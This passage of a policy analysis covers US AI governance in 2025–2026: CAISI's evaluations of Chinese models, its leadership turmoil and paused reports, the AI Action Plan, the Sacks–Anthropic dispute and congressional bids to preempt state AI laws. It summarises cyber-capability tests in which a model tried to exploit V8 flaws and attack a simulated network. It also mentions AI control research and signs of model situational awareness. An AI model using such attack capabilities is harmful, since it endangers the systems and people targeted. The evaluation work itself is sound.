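The center published its first major evaluation under the new name on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship in their answers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in May 2026 the center estimated that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but more capable than any other Chinese model it had assessed.

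UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows in more detail what such an evaluation involves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the testers published their findings a week later. They ran two main tests:

- **Software flaws:** The model tried to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is that the attacker can run any code on the machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average.
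- **A simulated company network:** The model tried to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in, so one success in ten does not mean the model could break into a well-defended company. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary users of those models would not have got the same results.

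The rest of the center's output was mostly technical. NIST lists a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after deployment, an initiative on standards for AI agents, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies might buy. The international network also kept publishing, under a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation rather than safety. On 24 November 2026, the center released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, and will accept comments until 22 February 2027.

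Since the June 2025 renaming, every model that NIST lists as the subject of an evaluation has been Chinese. American models appear in the reports mainly for comparison. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and they are useful to companies choosing a cheap model. But the reports offer little help to an outsider who wants to check what Anthropic or OpenAI discloses about its own latest model.

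The center does test American models privately. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, which *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) describes as similar to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center then had agreements with most of the leading American developers, more than it ever had under Biden. Later that month, Commerce took the section about the new agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

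### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

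The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Commerce gave a milder account of the dismissal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The timing makes the Post's explanation more convincing. Burns' employment history was already known, but somebody with the power to overrule Commerce seems to have noticed it late.

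A director who has worked at a frontier company may favor it, or may seem to, and the center also tests that company's competitors. The concern is legitimate, but it applies to many of the people who know how to test these models. For example, Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names as the center's head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026)). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, took over as acting director. He was still acting director in November,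 according to ABC News.

### The halt in public reports

In June 2026, between Burns' dismissal and Fall's resignation, officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's 2 June order on voluntary review of new models. The center could still test models internally and share results with other agencies.

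Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of what a model can attack may help attackers choose their tools. But the center can publish its overall conclusions and leave out the dangerous details, as it presumably did before.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on grounds of competition in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the National Security Agency's larger role but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

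Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent harsher questions to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons behind the directors' departures, the removal of the agreements from the website and the blocked reports. He also complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its AI plan, had asked the center to study them. Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted him. The evidence for an ouster is much stronger in Burns' case.

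The center published its assessment of Kimi K3 six weeks after the reported instruction, and it also published assessments of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, that summer. ABC News's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or they may have relaxed the instruction without saying so. The center published no separate evaluation of an American frontier model in the months that followed.

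A company can still mention the government's findings in its own system card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, and none from the American center. The public cannot tell whether the American testers found fewer problems or reported them only in confidence.

### The center's budget and its British counterpart's

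Funding probably explains part of the difference. ABC News reports that the center is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 because the center had also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It put the British institute's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times the center's. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and just under $90 million.

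The center's regular allocation is no larger than the institute's first budget, although it now has agreements with five developers instead of two and an additional program on Chinese models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and members of Congress have proposed establishing it in law. A larger budget would let it test more models, but companies and officials could still ignore the results. Transformer wrote in July that the center had played only a minor role when the administration restricted two Anthropic models in June, although it appears to have tested one of them days earlier.

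### CAISSI and the White House

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. After the order, in autumn 2026, the body was renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission barely changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

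A new body above it, the Super Intelligence Force, may matter more. Trump announced the force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups. Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it (Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Trump Launches Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). Trump said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)).

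In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account ABC News carried does not identify the office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the center. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but pointed to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

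Critics reasonably fear that political staff will change or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, but the center already had little independence. It belongs to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and the White House had removed one of the center's directors and restricted its reports even when the center formally answered only to Commerce. An informal link to the White House makes such interference easier, and harder for Congress to trace, because staff may change a draft after a conversation, without a written order.

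Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The British institute offers some support for this. Like the American center, it has no regulatory power, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged that it has more influence across government than the American center. If Trump's advisers had taken the center's tests seriously in June, their decision on Anthropic's models might have been based on better evidence.

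But the British institute also publishes much of its work, so outsiders can see when ministers ignore it. The American center would gain influence without that check. The promised money is uncertain too, because Congress sets the center's regular budget. A permanent director, if Commerce finds one, will know that the White House removed Burns after four days and that no law prevents it from doing so again.

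## The AI Action Plan and the case for dominance

Trump's January orders had made dominance the goal with little explanation. Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first full explanation on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he told world leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Almost four months later, the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name.

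### Vance in Paris

Britain had hosted the first summit in this series, on AI safety, in November 2023. Vance said he would speak about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that American workers should gain from it. He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he did not say how his government would handle the remaining concerns.

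*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomed the speech and praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle in favor of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires a company to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas permissionless innovation lets the company sell it unless somebody shows that it does harm. If a developer admitted that it could not verify its model's safety, a precautionary regulator would treat the admission as a reason to wait, while a permissionless one would allow the sale because nobody had yet shown any harm.

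The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The refusal is weak evidence that the United States was rejecting AI safety. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain refused too, partly because it thought the text avoided hard questions about national security.

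The declaration contained little safety policy to reject. France wanted to attract investment, and CSIS found that AI safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Other governments were already moving toward Vance's position, though he expressed it much more bluntly.

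### The plan and its attack on red tape

Vance promised an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (his special adviser for AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (then acting national security adviser) signed its introduction. They compared competition over AI to the space race and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily.

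The plan has three pillars:

- **Innovation:** removing regulation, encouraging companies and agencies to use AI, and supporting research.
- **Infrastructure:** faster permits for data centers, more electricity and more American chip factories.
- **International diplomacy and security:** selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and studying the national security risks of frontier models.

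The plan is legally weaker than an executive order. It consists mostly of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, and AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying primarily to government rather than to the private sector. On the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, covering data center permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None of them dealt with dangerous abilities in frontier models. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, so by July 2026 at the latest.

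The plan's first pillar begins with "red tape". It directs the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that do so unnecessarily. There was little federal regulation of frontier models to remove, because Biden's order had been revoked and the Commerce Department had never finished its reporting rule.

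The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to AI companies as it does to others. The White House recommended reviewing every investigation the commission had opened under Biden to make sure that none rested on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended reviewing final orders and court injunctions, and seeking to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

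The administration also wanted agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related grants, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but left agencies to decide which laws were prudent. State legislators therefore could not have known in July 2025 whether a disclosure law, for example, would reduce their state's funding.

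### What the plan recommends on risk

The plan also discusses the dangers of AI at some length. The White House called for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the later chapters list specific tasks for doing so.

The plan's most important provision for frontier developers is evaluation. The administration wrote that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted the renamed institute, CAISI, to test for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", recruit leading researchers and keep its tests up to date. It reasoned that because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. On that view, test results that reveal dangers in an American model are useful intelligence even to officials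 who do not want to regulate its developer.

The AI Action Plan has a chapter on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and control, the study of how to keep a model within limits even if it behaves badly. The administration began the chapter by conceding that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. It justified this work on military grounds, saying that commanders cannot safely rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict.

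On biosecurity, the administration focused on companies that make DNA to order, because someone who has used a model to design a pathogen still needs the physical material. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

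The chapter on incident response is mainly about keeping services running when an AI system fails. NIST would help incident response teams prepare for AI failures, and the federal cybersecurity agency would add AI to the playbooks agencies follow after an attack. Officials would "encourage the responsible sharing" of information about AI vulnerabilities. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, wrote that he would be excited to see this work put into practice.

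| Recommendation | Duty to report or power to restrict? | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove federal red tape | Neither | Begun. The science office asked for public comments in September 2025. |
| Review Federal Trade Commission cases | Neither, and it could narrow the use of an existing power | At least partly done. In December 2025 the commission canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. |
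| Weigh state AI rules when awarding grants | Neither for developers | Trump ordered a version of this in December 2025. |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Neither, because developers take part voluntarily | Largely done. CAISI had agreements with five leading developers. |
| Test Chinese models | Neither | Done, with published results. |
| Research interpretability and control | Neither | Unclear for the DARPA program. CAISI published related work on testing. |
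| Require screening of DNA orders | Neither for AI developers, but a binding condition for federally funded laboratories | Unclear. Trump had ordered a revised screening framework in May 2025, and his science office missed the 90-day deadline. |
| Prepare for AI incidents | Neither | Partly done. Three agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026. |

The administration was willing to use compulsion in one area, DNA screening, where it wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Yet it relied on voluntary cooperation from the companies whose AI models might help design a pathogen. One defense of this difference is that a DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, while frontier models have no such settled test. But even without one, the government could require companies to report whatever results they have.

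People who worry about AI risk liked the plan more than one might expect from Vance's speech. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its support for safety testing and asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. LawAI, a legal think tank, praised the work on interpretability and evaluation, and wrote that giving the government the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against AI risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan made a start on personnel and expertise but proposed no new authority over frontier developers.

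### China, smaller firms and existing law

The administration's main reason for leaving developers free is competition with China. At a conference in October 2025, Sacks said that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and technical expertise to beat the United States in AI (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). American rules slow down only American companies, so a rule that makes American models a little safer could also make it more likely that the most powerful models are Chinese. Someone who takes the dangers of AI very seriously could accept this argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made this competition vivid in January 2025, when the release of its new model led to a 17 percent fall in Nvidia's share price.

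The argument is stronger against rules that slow companies down more. A ban on large training runs would set American companies back severely. Commerce estimated that Biden's reporting requirement would take little staff time, and it is hard to believe that this would decide a race. The administration's better argument is that reporting might lead to heavier regulation. The White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That may have been right about what Democrats wanted, but Congress would almost certainly have had to pass a law to create such a regime.

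Amodei accepted the goal of beating China but disputed the method. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) argued that a single state law covering only the largest companies was a small risk compared with selling China advanced chips that it cannot make itself. Restricting those sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he had a commercial interest in the restrictions. But the administration's own plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security and calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips.

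The second argument is that regulation burdens smaller firms most. In Paris, Vance complained that European privacy law left them with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and he promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students" working on AI. The economics are sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million audit takes 10 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 million a year, but 0.01 percent at one that earns $10 billion. Rules written early can also lock in a bad guess about how the technology will develop. Sacks added that a "patchwork" of state laws would multiply the burden.

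Lawmakers can address much of this objection by exempting small companies. California's September 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, requires only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Biden's main computing threshold also spared small companies, but his much lower threshold for biological models was more vulnerable to Vance's criticism.

Exemptions carry a risk, because a small company may build a dangerous model as training becomes cheaper. They also don't help a startup whose product depends on another company's frontier model if a rule delays that model's release. Amodei agreed with Sacks that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but he supported California's law because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. More than a year later, Congress had still not passed a federal standard.

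The administration also expected to rely heavily on existing law. Fraud and breaking into computers are illegal with or without a chatbot. In the plan, the White House suggested that regulators explore over time using evaluations "in their application of existing law to AI systems". In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe noted that this could lead to more regulation than the plan's tone implies, because evaluations might reveal risks that existing regimes could address. General laws can also be applied to new technology without legislators having to define a frontier model, which is difficult to do well. For example, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

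But most general laws apply only after somebody has done harm. That is tolerable for fake reviews, where a court can order a refund, but much less so for an engineered pathogen. General laws also do not usually require a developer to tell the government about a failed safety test before release. Existing law can be enough only if somebody enforces it, so the administration weakened its own argument by asking for a review of Federal Trade Commission cases that burden AI companies.

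### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Vance had also suggested in Paris that officials should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, because established firms often push hardest for them. This is a version of an old argument about regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

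In October 2025 Sacks applied this argument to Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had just published the text of a speech to a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called today's AI "a real and mysterious creature" and wrote that he was "deeply afraid". One of his reasons was that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the system card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. He wrote that the model sometimes seemed to act "as though it is aware that it is a tool". Clark asked the public to demand more information from companies like his own. He wrote that people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, should "force us to publish details on this".

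Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted in Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the plan, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

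The charge deserves serious consideration despite its tone. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, and Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, so it helped shape a law that regulates its own industry. A duty to publish safety documents adds little work for a company that already publishes them and more for a rival that has to start from nothing. A company's warnings about the danger of its own models can also be good advertising, because they imply that the models are powerful.

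Sacks's claim that Anthropic was hurting startups is much less convincing. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $7 billion, so SB 53's heaviest duties applied to it, while the exemption it had proposed protected startups. Amodei also pointed out that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers. Anthropic may well have hoped for an edge over other large AI companies such as Meta or xAI, but that is a smaller accusation than the one Sacks made.

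Almost everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that by his own account has invested in the company. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, ran a competing AI company. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House. Disqualifying speakers for having a commercial interest would exclude almost everyone with the knowledge to take part.

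### Evidence or lobbying?

In his speech, Clark said that a test had found more signs of situational awareness in a new model, and he asked the public to force companies to disclose more. The request is ordinary lobbying, and officials may reasonably ask who would benefit, so Sacks's charge is relevant to it. Whether the claim about the test is true doesn't depend on what Anthropic hopes to gain, and the charge bears on that claim only if Anthropic would have reported such a result whether or not it was true.

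A made-up example shows how much depends on that. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can seriously help with a cyberattack, and its developer then warns that it can. Assume that the developer would always give this warning if it were true:

- **An honest but excitable developer** would also give the warning in 20 percent of the cases where it was false. The probability of a real danger rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36 percent.
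- **A pure lobbyist** would give the warning every time. The probability stays at 10 percent, because the warning carries no information.

To dismiss the warning entirely, the official has to believe the developer is close to the second case. Sacks gave no evidence that Anthropic's test results were false or exaggerated. He had also signed a plan that called frontier models poorly understood, which is close to Clark's statement that developers are building "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand".

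An official who suspects a company of exaggerating risks has good reason to check. The government could require all large developers to submit the same test results, or it could run the tests itself. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore, if anything, an argument for mandatory reporting, since companies have less control over their message when the law decides what they must disclose. But politically, the charge works against such a requirement. Once the White House has called a company's warnings a lobbying strategy, an official who acts on one risks looking gullible, and an official who ignores one has an excuse regardless of what it says.

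That excuse did not always prevail. Eight months after Sacks's post, the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. Officials, unlike the public, could also check Anthropic's warnings against CAISI's private tests.

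## The 2025 attempts in Congress to suspend state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject an attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Sacks complained of a "state regulatory frenzy" in October, and Republicans tried again in November through the annual defense bill.

### The ten-year ban in the House

In May 2025, House Republicans were drafting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. The Energy and Commerce Committee included a moratorium on state AI laws in its part of the bill and approved that part 29 to 24, along party lines, on 14 May, according to the National Law Review. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the drafters had by then added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties.

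The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. That definition would include a bank's credit-scoring formula as well as a chatbot.

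The House also meant to exempt general laws that treat AI like any other system doing the same job. But the drafters joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to both make AI easier to deploy and avoid placing special burdens on it. A company could have argued that an ordinary consumer protection law did not qualify because it does nothing to promote AI.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had her staff work out which state laws the ban would reach. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, gives these examples among others:

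| Kind of law | Example | Effect of the ban, in Cantwell's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers and business users | Colorado's duty of reasonable care against discrimination by AI | Blocked |
| Privacy | The right to opt out of automated profiling, in 17 states | Blocked for AI systems |
| Sexual deepfakes | Victims' right to sue in Washington State | Probably blocked, though criminal penalties would survive |
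| Election deepfakes | Arizona's civil penalty | Blocked |
| Government use of AI | Maryland's impact assessments | Blocked for AI that the state buys |
| Imitation of performers | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice | Possibly blocked |

Cantwell opposed the ban and had reason to read it broadly, but she marked the cases where it was unclear whether the ban applied. Her list includes no safety disclosure laws for frontier developers because no state had yet enacted one. The ban would have applied to the ones that California and New York adopted later that year, because it covered documentation requirements and those laws carry civil rather than criminal penalties.

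### Broadband money and the Byrd Rule

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule it may contain only budgetary provisions. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken that rule. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. As Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains, states would have to comply with the ban to get funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program for extending broadband, to which the bill added $500 million.

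The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared this version in late June. People familiar with the process told Axios (2025) that setting aside $25 million of the new money for AI infrastructure contracts had helped.

It was unclear whether a state that kept its AI laws would lose only its share of the new $500 million or its share of the whole broadband program. Divided evenly among 50 states, the new money comes to $10 million each, which a state that valued its laws could easily refuse, while the whole program comes to about $850 million each. Cruz said that only the new money was at stake. Cantwell's side replied, in a paper published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that his provision blocked payments "under this section", and that the section was the entire broadband statute. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo by Arnold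 and Bullock (2025) for the legal think tank LawAI, also argues that a court would most likely read it that way.

MacDonough reopened her review. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she decided the condition could stay if it clearly applied only to the new $500 million. The ban was allowed under the budget rules, but as written it had lost nearly all of its financial leverage.

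Arnold and Bullock thought the provision might still have had force in another way, through lawsuits by AI companies. Cruz had written that participating states may not enforce their AI laws, and courts have read similar wording in the airline deregulation statute as allowing companies to sue. An AI company could have asked a federal judge to block a state from enforcing its law, even if the Commerce Department had taken no action against that state. Arnold and Bullock argued that this also broke the Byrd Rule, since a lawsuit by an outsider is not a condition of a grant.

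### The compromise and the vote

If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson openly opposed it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about her state's protections for musicians. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep general laws on matters such as child online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness (Insurance Journal, 2025).

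Those laws were protected only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell predicted that social media companies would call any attempt to protect children from their algorithms an undue burden. She also expected state robocall laws to lose protection, including one that Arkansas had enforced since 1981, because they treat automatic dialing differently from dialing by a person. Another analysis posted by the committee pointed to a comma that applied the burden test to the whole list of protected laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act burdens AI companies almost exclusively, so it would probably have failed the test that Blackburn had negotiated.

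Blackburn gave up the deal on Monday, a day after announcing it. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

In the final exchange, recorded in the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he blamed its collapse on outside interests, including Communist China and California's governor. He then withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", so he suggested removing the moratorium by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Early on 1 July, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to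 keep it. Trump signed the rest of the package on 4 July, as Inside Privacy reports.

### Why the Senate struck the ban

State officials of both parties had campaigned against the moratorium for weeks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general among the opponents. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors, and that parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to lawmakers. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Cruz had tied the ban to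 those grants to satisfy the budget rules, but doing so lost him support.

The 99 to 1 vote to strike the ban greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. The compromise had collapsed by the time of the roll call, and the ban's supporters gained nothing by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" a few hours earlier. He was not a neutral judge, but his own vote to strike shows that a yes did not always mean support for state regulation. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition. It attributed the defeat to how Republicans had written the proposal to fit the reconciliation rules, and noted that Cruz had already promised to reintroduce it.

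The vote to strike the moratorium did not commit senators to federal rules, and it created no duty to report and no power to restrict. Blackburn said that states should keep their laws because the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", citing its failure to pass bills on privacy and digital imitations. She was willing to preempt state laws once Congress had passed its own on children's safety and privacy. Congress did act on one narrow harm that spring, passing a bill against sharing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. But in their floor speeches on the moratorium, Cruz and Blackburn discussed children, artists and China, and neither mentioned models that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Their votes are therefore poor evidence of how they would respond if a developer disclosed such a model.

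### The defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking at adding a ban on state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump endorsed the idea the next day and asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Sacks and Scalise led the effort and wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California.

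The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the bill's drafters did not have to present the ban as a spending condition. But they needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats were hostile to the ban. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "a poison pill". In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also objected.

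The sponsors had still not published their wording on 2 December, two days before the full bill was expected (Adams (2025), *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*). Opponents could assume the worst about which laws it would block. That same day Scalise gave up on adding the measure to the defense bill, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that he was still looking for another (Bloomberg Government (2025), *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*). Congress passed the defense bill that month with many other AI provisions (Kraus (2026), *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). On 11 December Trump instead targeted state AI laws through Executive Order 14365.

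The December attempt failed without a roll call, so the number of opponents is unknown. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggests that this defeat may have hurt the industry more than the one in July. That seems right, because in July supporters could blame the budget rules for forcing them to write an awkward proposal. In December they were free of those rules and had the president's backing, but they still could not find enough votes.

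### A patchwork and its cost

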